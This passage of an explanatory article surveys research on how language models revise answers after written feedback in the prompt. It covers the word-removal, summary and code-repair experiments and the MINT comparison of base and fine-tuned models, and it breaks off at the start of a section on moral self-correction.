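# How Language Models Learn from Written Feedback in the Prompt without Preference Training

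## What it means to learn from feedback in the prompt

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a huge collection of documents, and most then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. After that its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, stay fixed. The model can still get better at a task during a conversation, because the input for each new answer includes everything written so far. Commonly, someone criticizes the model's answer, and the model writes a second one that takes the criticism into account. Models can do this, at least in part, even without training on judgements about which answers are better.

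Suppose a user asks a model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The user replies "Don't include n", and the model tries again with `list(range(1, n))`. Python's `range` stops one short of its upper limit, so the first version runs up to n and the second stops at n − 1. The request, the first answer and the comment come from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. They measured how the comment changed the probability of each piece of the original code, and did not ask for a second version. Their model, Qwen3-8B, had already gone through extensive training after the text-prediction stage, so the exchange illustrates the ability but doesn't show that models without such training have it.

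### Notation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

Here π is that distribution over answers, x is the task, y₀ is the attempt, f is the feedback and y₁ is the revision. The attempt is drawn from π(y₀ | x), where the bar means "given", and the revision is drawn from π(y₁ | x, y₀, f). Both use the same π because the weights are the same, and only the text to the right of the bar has grown. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) uses the same notation for revision, with different letters.

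The feedback gain is the success rate with feedback minus the success rate without it, in percentage points. A model that fails once may succeed on a second try by luck, so the fair comparison gives it the same number of tries without feedback. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds its measure around this comparison. Pass@K counts a task as solved if any of K independent draws from π(y | x) passes a check. Seq@K also allows K attempts, but each one after the first has the earlier attempts and the feedback in its prompt. Over 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the two scores correlated at 0.68, largely because both include the same first attempt. Subtracting the first attempt's score lowered the correlation to −0.08. This suggests that a model's ability to use feedback is distinct from its chance of succeeding on a retry by luck, though the sample is small and the models were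 all post-trained commercial or open ones.

### What each training stage adds

Pretraining comes first and produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and most researchers call a base model. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the objective. For a document with tokens w₁, w₂, …, the developer adjusts the weights to maximize the sum of log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), averaged over the corpus. The only signal is which token came next, but there is a great deal of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

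Supervised fine-tuning uses almost the same objective as pretraining but different text. The developer collects instructions paired with good responses and trains the model to assign higher probability to the response tokens. The pairs add information about what a suitable response looks like. To train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

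Preference training adds comparisons between outputs. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs less computation because it trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

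Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards replaces the human judge with a program. The model samples answers to a mathematics or coding problem, the program tests them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls it "a sculptor, not a source", meaning that it can only strengthen attempts the model already makes.

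Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct both follow that textbook order, but other developers do not. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after post-training, includes Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO, and OLMo 3 RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference training entirely for reasoning and agent work. So a model without preference training may still have been trained with a program that marked its answers right or wrong. The clearest examples of models trained without either are base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning, though the contents of the training text can raise doubts even about these.

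### Why the ability is puzzling

A page in the pretraining corpus might show a programmer posting faulty code, a second programmer pointing out the fault, and the first posting a repaired version. Pretraining teaches the model to assign high probability to every token on the page, to the faulty code as much as to the repair, with no score marking either as better.

Supervised fine-tuning complicates this only a little. Human judgement influences the data, since contractors try to write good answers, but the training never compares a worse answer with a better one or scores either. So far, then, nothing has trained the model to improve an answer. To use the feedback "Don't include n", the model must still shift its predictions away from code to which it had just assigned high probability and toward correct code.

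Some base models can learn from feedback in the prompt, at least in a simple form. Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a sentence containing up to ten offensive words, along with feedback to remove up to three specific ones. The largest base model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the target sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the version with 1 billion parameters. The result is modest, the task is artificial, and a sceptic could call it instruction-following. Unless that objection can be answered, the figure is weak evidence of learning from feedback.

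### Three things that look like it

Learning from feedback in the prompt is a form of in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in its prompt while the weights stay fixed. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for learning from demonstrations. For example, a prompt lists "hello -> bonjour" and "thank you -> merci", and the model completes "goodbye ->". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* for a much wider sense that covers any sequence in which earlier context improves later predictions. They treat demonstrations as one narrow kind, alongside instructions, explanations and even working out what a pronoun refers to. Feedback also fits this wider sense, which is why it is easy to confuse with these other kinds.

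Copying demonstrations is the easiest to rule out. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones barely reduced performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks across 12 models, including GPT-3. The demonstrations mostly showed the model which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to lay out the answer. Feedback cannot work like that, because changing "Don't include n" to "Start from 0" changes which revision is right. The only demonstration in a feedback prompt is also the rejected attempt, so a model that merely continued the pattern would write `range(1, n + 1)` again. Some models do roughly this. Yen and colleagues found that Qwen3 Coder Flash, a post-trained coding model, resubmitted its failed program unchanged in 48% of its revisions.

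Following a new instruction is much harder to separate from learning from feedback. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user reads a long explanation and types "be concise". One commercial model shortened the explanation. Another replied that it would keep its later responses concise, but left the explanation unchanged. The first model treated the words as feedback on its explanation, and the second treated them as an instruction for later responses.

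"Don't include n" has the same ambiguity. Counting from 1 to n ordinarily includes n, so the first answer was a fair reading of the request, and the comment works as a late addition to it. A competent model could write `range(1, n)` from the task and the comment alone, without seeing the attempt. A comment such as "your upper limit is off by one" is different, since it means nothing without the code it refers to. One test is therefore to compare π(y₁ | x, y₀, f) with π(y₁ | x, f). If removing the attempt makes no difference, the model is following an instruction. Knowing how a model was trained does not settle whether it is doing this, because base models also respond to instructions to some degree, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. The word-removal result is open to the same doubt, because the model needs the sentence in the prompt but does not have to treat it as a failed attempt.

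Improvements stored in a model's weights persist when the user opens a new conversation, unlike those that depend on feedback in the prompt. The same papers often involve both. Scheurer and colleagues use feedback in the prompt to obtain better summaries and then fine-tune a model on them. Hübotter and colleagues use self-distillation, training the model without the feedback to match its own predictions made with the feedback present. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) treats the weights and the prompt as separate channels and tests them in combination. Adding reinforcement learning with GRPO, a standard method, to in-context learning raised the average result. On a software-repair benchmark, adding self-distillation left fewer attempts unfinished but lowered the success rate.

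Klissarov and colleagues combine weight training with in-context learning. They use reinforcement learning to train a model on conversations with a teacher so that it makes better use of comments later. The weights are fixed during later conversations, so the improvement within them is still in-context learning. But because the model acquired this skill through reinforcement learning, the results cannot show what text prediction achieves alone.

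### How much the feedback leaves to do

Comments vary widely in how much they leave the reader to work out. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) borrows a classification from education research, in which feedback can rate current performance, explain what was wrong with past behaviour, or suggest what to do next. A numerical reward is a special case of written feedback, because it can be put into a sentence such as "You've received a reward of X".

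Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) quantify the difference in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. Their learner must find a hidden solution of L steps, with S possible choices at each step. The last column below gives the order of magnitude of their measure of difficulty, which is roughly the amount of trial and error required.

| Feedback | In the running example | What the model must still do | Difficulty |
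|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Wrong." | Find the fault and a repair | S^L |
| Location of the first fault | "Look at the upper limit." | Find a repair | S × L |
| Fix for the first fault | "Don't include n." | Carry out the change | L |
| Full solution | `range(1, n)` | Copy it | constant |

With five steps and ten choices per step, the first three rows come to about 100,000, 50 and 5. With only a verdict, the learner has to try whole solutions. If it also knows where the first fault lies, it can settle one step at a time, though it still has to try the choices for that step. If it is given the fix, it doesn't have to search through those choices. These figures assume that the learner can always tell which solutions a comment rules out, which a language model may not be able to do. Even "Don't include n" describes a result, so the model has to work out that it should remove `+ 1`.

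Finding a fault and repairing it are also separate skills. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked models to identify the first wrong step in short chains of reasoning. GPT-4 did best, and it was right 52.9% of the time. The researchers then took chains written by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a Google model, and had the same model rewrite them from the known faulty step onward. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the model rewrote from a random step. The prompt in the second experiment contained no comment, so the results show how much it helps to know where the error is, but not whether a model would understand a written description of the location. Models have improved a great deal at both skills since 2023, but the distinction still matters.

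Yen and colleagues gave 2026 models tasks that required specialist knowledge and measured the share of requirements missed in a first answer that were met in the best later answer. The share was 36.5% with independent retries and 34.4% with a bare verdict. With a written critique from a model that had not seen the marking criteria, it was 36.8%, so a longer comment doesn't help if it carries no new information. When the critic had seen the criteria, the share rose to 73.8%. In coding, however, a bare verdict lifted Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 17 to 26 points over independent retries, apparently because Sonnet could work out why its program had failed. Two weaker models changed by at most 3.3 points.

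Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, compared the feedback "The answer is wrong!" with explanations from a stronger model that was given the correct answer. After up to ten rounds on a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with the explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than with the bare sentence. This comparison is only fair if the model cannot copy the answer from the explanations, so Jiang and colleagues masked the final answer wherever it appeared. Klissarov and colleagues checked whether their own teacher model gave answers away and flagged 0.3% of cases.

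Nearly all of these figures come from models with extensive post-training, and only the GPT-3 result comes from a known base model. They show that feedback in the prompt can work, and that it works better when it contains more information. It remains unclear whether a model trained only to predict text or imitate demonstrations can use criticism, apart from any gains from retrying, copying or following plain instructions. If it can, it must have learned this from something in ordinary text, and we would need to find out what that was and what the network computes as a result. The jump from 1.7% to 38.5% between two sizes of GPT-3 and the gap between Sonnet and the weaker coding models suggest that the ability depends heavily on general capability.

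## Revising text after a written correction

The first experiments that could test whether models use a written correction when revising text date from 2021 to 2023. The models were far weaker than today's, but most had no preference training, only pretraining and sometimes supervised fine-tuning. A second attempt can succeed without the comment's help, so the useful comparisons are with revisions made with no comment or with a comment on a different piece of work.

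### Deleting named words

The word-removal task first appeared in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), a short forerunner of the 2023 paper. A program wrote the sentences by drawing one to ten insults from a list of 25 and combining them with the words "nice person", so that something sensible would remain after every insult was removed. It made 50 sentences for each number of insults.

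The prompt contained a sentence, then a correction naming up to three words, and then the first two words of the answer. For example, given the sentence "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot" and the correction "The ideal text should remove the word jerk, but otherwise be unchanged", the model had to continue "You are" with "such a nice person and an idiot".

Scheurer and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so each model had a single try. An answer counted only if it matched the target exactly. Even in this example, deleting "jerk" is not enough, because the target also lacks the comma before "and an idiot".

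The table gives the percentage of exact matches, with standard errors. OpenAI had fine-tuned the FeedME models on human demonstrations and on highly rated model outputs. The sizes of the smaller models are estimates from outside OpenAI.

| | Ada (about 0.35B) | Babbage (about 1B) | Curie (about 6.7B) | Davinci (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.7 | 38.5 ± 1.3 |
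| FeedME (fine-tuned) | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 6.0 ± 0.6 | 35.8 ± 1.3 |

The largest base model scored 2.7 points higher than its fine-tuned counterpart. That lead is only about one and a half standard errors, too small to show that fine-tuning did harm, but the results don't suggest that fine-tuning was necessary either. Both models failed more than 60% of the time. The 2022 figures are almost the same, though that paper calls the fine-tuned models InstructGPT, a name most readers now associate with RLHF.

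The experiment has no condition without the correction, but one is hardly necessary because nothing in the sentence shows which insults to remove. A model could ignore the correction and delete all of them. This would be right 11% of the time if every sentence appeared with every possible number of removals, which would fit the reported standard errors. Only the two largest models scored higher, both by a wide margin, so they must have used the words of the correction. The steep rise in the last column may partly reflect the all-or-nothing scoring.

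General skill at rewriting cannot explain the result, but the model only had to make a specified correction to a sentence it had not written.

### Revising summaries

Comments on a summary usually leave the model more to do. Scheurer and colleagues took posts from Reddit, many of them requests for personal advice, and had the largest FeedME model summarize each one in at most 48 tokens. They used FeedME for this task because it was instruction-tuned, so these results don't show what text prediction alone can do. Hired annotators then commented on each summary's most important shortcoming. On the 5,000 training posts, 77% of the comments were about missing information and 16% about factual errors.

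FeedME received the post, its own summary and the comment, and wrote five revisions. For comparison, it also revised summaries when asked to improve them without a comment. Human evaluators ranked the results, with ties counting as half a win, so a revision as good as the first summary would score 50%. Crowd workers also checked whether each revision addressed the comment's main point.

| Second summary | Preferred to the first summary | Fixed the main fault |
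|---|---|---|
| Revised without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revised with the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revised with the comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written from scratch by a person | 83.2% | 74.0% |

Most of the improvement in overall quality came from rewriting. Asking for a better summary was enough to reach 59.4%, and the comment added 4.5 points, about one and a half standard errors. The comment had a much larger effect on the specific fault, adding 18.8 points, which is hard to explain unless the model used it. The result in the third row can't be credited to the comment alone, because the revisions written without a comment had no best-of-five selection.

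Length probably helped too. The first summaries averaged 29 tokens and the human ones 41, so there was room to add things. Choosing the longest of the five revisions beat choosing one at random 65% of the time. The researchers' own method, which asks a model whether the revision incorporates the feedback, did so 56% of the time.

Comments appeared to help more in a 2022 study by Scheurer and colleagues, who used only 100 posts and wrote the comments and judged the results themselves. Revisions written without a comment were often exact copies of the first summary and scored about 50%. Revisions written with a comment scored 60.5%, and choosing the best of 20 raised the score to 67%. The chosen revisions included at least one point from the comment 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions written without it.

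One example suggests why the gap was so wide. The first summary was about whether a woman should ask her "committed boyfriend" if he had lied about visiting an old flame. The comment called for dropping "committed" and adding that the visit came early in the relationship, that he had already denied it when they were both drunk, and that he had lied before. The chosen revision made all of these changes. The revision written without the comment kept "committed" and added only that she was torn. The model clearly used the comment, but the comment supplied nearly all the new content. In 2023 the annotators were not instructed to say how the summary should change, and their comments averaged only 20 tokens.

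Scheurer and colleagues also reported that comments helped most when the first summary was bad. When the first summary ranked fourth out of five, revisions made with a comment beat it 83% of the time, compared with 49% for revisions made without one. When it ranked second, revisions made with a comment beat it only 8% of the time. The pattern is plausible, but the ranks and win rates came from the same comparison. A summary in second place ranked below only one of the other four, so the 8% figure was bound to be low.

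### Training on the revisions

The revisions were a means to an end. Scheurer and colleagues wanted training data, and their method, imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), stores the effect of the comments in a model's weights. In the notation used earlier, where x is the task, y₀ the attempt, f the feedback and y₁ the revision, it works like this:

1. A model writes an attempt y₀, and a person writes feedback f on it.
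2. A model reads x, y₀ and f and writes several revisions. For the summaries there were five.
3. An instruction-tuned model reads each revision and answers whether it incorporates the feedback. The score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), averaged over five wordings of the question. The revision with the highest score, y₁*, goes into the training set.
4. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to increase log π(y₁* | x). This prompt contains neither the attempt nor the feedback, so the model learns to produce the improved answer straight away.

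The cycle can then start again with the new model.

The justification begins with an ideal distribution over answers, p*(y₁ | x) ∝ exp(βR), where R is the quality of an answer and β controls how strongly the distribution favours the best ones. Nobody can sample from this directly. ILF samples from the revision process instead:

q(y₁ | x) = Σ π(y₁ | x, y₀, f) p(f | x, y₀) π(y₀ | x),

where the sum runs over possible attempts and comments. Importance sampling, the standard correction for drawing from the wrong distribution, would weight each revision by p*/q. But q is too hard to compute, so Scheurer and colleagues treat it as equal for all the sampled revisions. They also let β grow without limit, which puts all the weight on the revision with the highest score. What remains is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The argument depends on revisions being better than attempts in the first place,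 so ILF can only work if the model in step 2 can already use feedback in its prompt (or can at least rewrite well).

FeedME wrote both the attempts and the revisions. The model that learned from them was the 175-billion-parameter base GPT-3, because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for FeedME. Evaluators compared the models' summaries of 698 new posts with human-written ones. When the training set had 5,000 examples, they preferred the ILF model's summary to the human-written one 31.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% after fine-tuning on human-written summaries, 27.3% after fine-tuning on FeedME's unrevised summaries, and 22.5% for FeedME without further training.

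The comparison with unrevised summaries isolates the effect of the revision step, which added 4 points. The lead over human-written training data is less certain. In a second evaluation, with a different set of competing summaries, ILF scored 36.0% and fine-tuning on human summaries scored 35.4%. The best result was 50.8%, about level with the human writers. It required generating 64 summaries with the ILF model and picking one with a reward model trained on human comparisons, so preference data contributed to it.

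In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues reported human-level summaries from only 100 comments, with a 51% win rate against the summaries Reddit users had attached to their own posts. For the later study, they commissioned new human summaries, which evaluators preferred to the Reddit ones 72% of the time. ILF with 100 examples won 19.6% of comparisons against the new summaries, the same as fine-tuning on unrevised summaries, and did worse than FeedME with no further training. The two studies also differed in who wrote the feedback, who judged the summaries and how the method chose among revisions, so the better human summaries may not explain the whole drop.

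Repeating the cycle for three rounds of 100 examples each did no better than a single round of 300, with a win rate of 50.9%. Fine-tuning the base model on the combined data from all three rounds did better, with a win rate of 55.6%. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that a model fine-tuned repeatedly forgets some of what it learned earlier.

### Repairing programs

Programs are easier to judge than summaries because a test suite can be used to check whether a repair works. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), people helped a general-purpose pretrained model with 50 short Python problems by giving up to four hints in ordinary language. The hints could mention variable names but not include large pieces of code.

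A one-sentence correction raised the share of solved problems by more than giving the model five attempts instead of one, which is a fair comparison. With hints, the model also solved 10 problems it could not solve alone, although each further hint added less. But some hints clarified a vague problem statement after the person had looked at the tests, so a better problem statement might have worked as well as a correction.

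Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, used CodeGen-Mono, a base model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on general text and then on code. The model wrote 30 programs for each of 974 beginner-level Python tasks, and on 321 tasks every program failed. For each of these 321 tasks, annotators picked a failed program that looked relatively easy to fix and explained what was wrong with it and how to repair it.

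In one case the task was to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The program sorted the list and added the first three numbers, whatever their sign. According to the comment, the program needed to ignore negatives and zero, and the repaired version had one extra line that filtered them out.

Chen and colleagues gave CodeGen-Mono one worked example of a repair, followed by a failed program and a comment on it. In the control condition, they shuffled the comments so that each program came with a comment about something else. The rest of the prompt, including the worked example, stayed the same. With the right comment, 2.0% of single repairs passed the tests, compared with 0.4% with the wrong one. The chance that at least one of ten repairs would pass was 13.8% with the right comment and 4.0% with the wrong one.

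This is some of the best early evidence that a base model can use written feedback. The model had not been trained on human preferences or on demonstrations of following instructions, and the advantage disappeared when the comment no longer matched the program. However, the success rates are very low, and the test used only tasks the model had already failed 30 times. The comparison also lacks a condition with no comment. If irrelevant comments misled the model, the 9.8-point gap between 13.8% and 4.0% overstates how much feedback helped.

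A small amount of supervised fine-tuning improved the model's ability to repair programs using written comments. Chen and colleagues trained a copy of CodeGen-Mono on only 44 examples, each with a failed program, a comment and a human-written repair. On 128 other tasks, 19% of its single repairs passed, rising to 47% with ten tries. Such improvement from so few examples suggests that the base model already had much of the ability needed but didn't reliably produce a repair when the prompt called for one. The shuffled-comment test applies only to the untuned model, so it is unclear how much of the 47% depends on what the comments said. Repairs passed less often when the comments described more bugs.

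For the final step of ILF, Chen and colleagues used the tests instead of a model to judge revisions. They took one successful repair for each of 78 tasks and fine-tuned a fresh copy of CodeGen-Mono to write those programs from the task description alone. The table compares its results on 100 new tasks with those of copies fine-tuned on other programs. In two of the comparisons, text-davinci-002, a later FeedME model, wrote both the comments and the repairs.

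| Fine-tuning data | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Official solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs by text-davinci-002, one example in its prompt | 19% | 55% |
| Repairs by text-davinci-002, two examples in its prompt | 25% | 59% |
| Human-written repairs | 33% | 68% |
| ILF repairs | 36% | 68% |

ILF raised the single-try success rate by 10 points, and the journal version that combined this work with the summaries, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), gives the same figure. Human-written repairs came within 3 points of ILF, a difference that means little on 100 tasks. Both kinds of repair corrected mistakes in CodeGen-Mono's own programs. The official solutions included more code to which the model assigned very low probability, and Chen and colleagues think this made them harder to learn from. If so, part of ILF's advantage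 comes from training on correct code that resembles what the model already writes, and the comments matter mainly as a way to obtain that code.

The comments from text-davinci-002 were poor. In a sample of 50, 14% said the faulty program needed no changes and 8% were irrelevant, whereas none of the human comments was irrelevant. The model's repairs were often correct even when its comments were wrong. A correct repair after a useless comment must come from the model's general ability to write code, so success rates alone would have overstated how much the feedback helped.

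### Critiques written by the model itself

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to write critiques and use them. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and addresses him at the end as "Minecraft Steve". The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention the video game setting, and the revision added "in the video game Minecraft". The critique didn't include the game's name, so the reviser had to find it in the passage.

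All the training was supervised. Contractors wrote summaries, then critiques of model-written summaries, and a revision addressing each critique. This produced 14,323 revision examples for the main task, plus 19,194 from other summarization and question-answering tasks. Half of the revision examples omitted the critique during training, so the same model learned to revise with and without one, which allows a direct comparison of π(y₁ | x, y₀, f) with π(y₁ | x, y₀). The comparison shows what imitation can teach without reinforcement learning, but not what a base model would do, since these models had trained on thousands of examples of the skill being tested.

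The models also learned to make yes-or-no predictions about whether a summary had a flaw and whether a critique was valid and helpful. Saunders and colleagues did not use these predictions as rewards in training, but they used them afterwards to choose among outputs, so human opinions about quality still influenced the results.

The experiment used five pretrained models of different capability, and each one critiqued and revised its own summaries. For the smallest models, revision had little or no effect, with or without a critique. They could normally keep the original if they judged the revision to be worse, and when the researchers removed this option, the small models' critique-based revisions were exceptionally bad. The larger models improved their summaries with or without critiques. Critiques led to better revisions only when the model wrote several, scored each for helpfulness and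 used the best one. A single critique had no clear advantage over revising without one.

Writing and scoring several critiques takes extra computation, which could instead be used to write more summaries or revisions. Writing eight new summaries from scratch and keeping the best did about as well as revising with a selected critique. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to do better than either, though the results were noisy. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), that better critiques led to better improvements than worse ones or none, but left out the comparison with methods that use a similar amount of computation.

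Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a comment on a summary and then a revision. Evaluators preferred its revisions to human summaries 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for a model trained on revisions alone. The researchers suspect that writing both was too hard for the model, or that they had too little data.

These results are only weak evidence against using feedback from outside, because a critique that a model writes about its own summary contains no information from anyone else, and if the revision fails, either the critique or the reviser could be at fault. The critiques in Saunders and colleagues' study did contain something useful, since people who read them found deliberately planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% without them. But the models were better at recognizing a flawed summary than at explaining what was wrong with it, and on this task the gap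 did not shrink as the models became more capable. Choosing among eight revisions may have worked so well because the model could reject a bad summary without having to explain why it was bad.

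## Base models compared with supervised and preference-trained models

Base GPT-3 removed specified words about as well as its fine-tuned counterpart, but that task is very easy. MINT, a benchmark by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), allows a comparison on harder tasks. It covers several base models and versions of them that developers had fine-tuned on demonstrations or trained with RLHF.

### Seven matched pairs

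MINT has 586 problems. Of these, 316 test mathematics and other reasoning, 136 test Python programming, and 134 come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulator in which the model does household chores by issuing commands. The model gets five turns per problem. In each turn it can either run Python code and see the output or propose a solution. It can propose at most two solutions per problem.

Wang and colleagues ran each model under two conditions. In the first, a simulated user does nothing except say "Your answer is wrong" when a solution fails. In the second, GPT-4, which has not seen the correct solution, also comments on every turn. Both conditions allow five turns, so the gain from feedback cannot be due to extra attempts.

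The table shows success rates in percent. Code Llama and Lemur are Llama 2 models with further pretraining on code.

| Model | Later training | Without comments | With comments | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 9.7 | 14.7 | +4.9 |
| | RLHF | 7.3 | 9.0 | +1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | none | 14.5 | 23.2 | +8.7 |
| | RLHF | 11.9 | 17.6 | +5.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | none | 26.4 | 35.3 | +8.9 |
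| | RLHF | 17.9 | 26.6 | +8.7 |
| Code Llama 7B | none | 4.3 | 16.2 | +11.9 |
| | supervised | 8.7 | 25.9 | +17.2 |
| Code Llama 13B | none | 18.4 | 31.9 | +13.5 |
| | supervised | 14.5 | 22.4 | +7.8 |
| Code Llama 34B | none | 28.2 | 42.7 | +14.5 |
| | supervised | 17.1 | 27.3 | +10.2 |
| Lemur 70B | none | 26.3 | 33.8 | +7.5 |
| | supervised | 37.0 | 43.7 | +6.7 |

All seven base models did better with comments. The largest Code Llama base model reached 84.3% on the household chores, about the same as GPT-4. So models can use written feedback on fairly realistic tasks without supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

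It is less clear how much the base models worked out for themselves, because the comments came from a much stronger model. GPT-4 solved 69.5% of the problems on its own, and its comments sometimes included the correction. In one published exchange, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial chat model, got a sign wrong when multiplying the roots of a cubic equation. GPT-4 replied with the correct formula and the numbers already filled in, so GPT-3.5 only had to calculate the result. When GPT-4 commented on its own work, which added no outside knowledge, its score fell by 0.7 points.

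The content of the comments mattered, at least for GPT-3.5. It gained 15.1 points from full comments, but only 2.7 when GPT-4 labelled each turn good or bad without explaining why. Full comments given only on proposed solutions raised its score by 4.1 points. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this test on a base model.

### Does tuning hurt?

The tuned model gained less than its base version in six of the seven pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF generally hurt performance over several turns, but they add that results from Llama 2 alone can't establish this for RLHF in general. The differences in gain are also small. If the four success rates behind each comparison are treated as independent, the standard error is 2.5 to 3.9 points, and no difference reaches two standard errors. The true errors are probably smaller because all the models faced the same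 problems, but a single pair is still weak evidence.

For Llama 2, RLHF did nearly all its harm on one type of task, household chores. Without comments, the 70B model solved 105 problems after RLHF, down from 155. Chores account for the whole drop of 50, since the model also solved five more reasoning problems and five fewer programming problems. The contrast is larger at 13B, where RLHF raised the number of reasoning problems solved from 11 to 62 and cut the number of chores from 67 to 5. A general loss of ability over several turns would not explain why reasoning improved while chores got worse.

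Formatting errors may explain part of the 7B Llama 2 model's decline after RLHF. MINT requires the model to put code and solutions inside particular tags, and a turn without them is wasted. The 7B model wasted about 20% of its turns after RLHF, compared with 9% before. Formatting cannot explain the decline at 13B, where the RLHF model wasted a smaller share of its turns than the base model (5% against 7%). Wang and colleagues give no such figures for the 70B RLHF model. The 7B Code Llama base model wasted 58% of its turns and its tuned version only 7%, which probably helps explain why this was the only pair in which tuning increased the gain.

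Some tuned models had picked up odd habits from their training data. On every programming problem, the 34B Code Llama Instruct model wrapped its program in the wrong tags, which its developers had used when generating training examples. In one exchange, GPT-4 pointed out both the wrong tags and a flaw in the program's logic. The model resubmitted the same answer, then corrected the tags but not the flaw. Leaving out the programming problems narrows the difference in gain at this size from 4.3 points to about 2.4.

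Vicuna, a supervised version of Llama 2 trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, had a similar problem. About 15% of those conversations contain a stray backslash before an underscore, which is a syntax error in Python. The 13B Vicuna model reproduced this error on 87% of the chores, where many command names contain an underscore. In one programming exchange, it apologized and promised to remove the backslashes after each of three comments in a row, but wrote them again each time. Its feedback gain was only 2.1 points, compared with 8.7 for the Llama 2 base model of the same size. The 7B Vicuna model made the error much less often and gained 9.0 points, compared with 4.9 for its base model.

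Supervised fine-tuning lowered the 13B Code Llama model's gain from 13.5 to 7.8 points, and the gain fell on all three types of problem. This drop is harder to attribute to wasted turns or wrong tags, because the tuned model wasted fewer turns than the base model and used the wrong tags on only 2% of programming problems.

Even there, the prompt may have favoured the base model, because every MINT prompt includes a worked example. The programming example contains a program with the wrong operator and, in the feedback condition, a comment identifying the mistake, followed by the repaired program. A base model therefore sees how to use a comment before it has to do so itself. The ALFWorld examples match the type of chore. In one, a program searches every likely place for a lettuce, washes it and puts it on the table, and a model told to wash something else could reuse most of that code.

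Base models tend to be good at following examples of this kind. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) scaled down the strength of instruction tuning in several model families, which made the models better at learning from examples in the prompt but worse at following instructions. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) measures how well models adapt to examples that call for something other than their default behaviour. On tasks with free-text answers, the instruction-tuned model predicted the right text less well than its base model in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in 2. Prediction loss does not measure success at revising, but these results fit the idea that MINT's base models benefited from the examples. The size of any benefit cannot be known without a version of MINT that has no worked example.

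The gain from comments can also be misleading when two models start from different success rates. Lemur's gain fell slightly after fine-tuning, but its success rate with comments rose from 33.8% to 43.7%. The gain as a share of the problems unsolved without comments is about 10% for the base model and 11% for the tuned one. Fine-tuning made Lemur better at the tasks but barely changed how well it used feedback. Wang and colleagues suspect that Lemur and the smaller Vicuna did well because their fine-tuning data included multi-turn conversations.

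### When more preference training helped

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study, suggests the opposite. It tested whether dialogue models would avoid stereotypes and discrimination when told to. The models had between 810 million and 175 billion parameters and were tested after 50 to 1,000 steps of RLHF.

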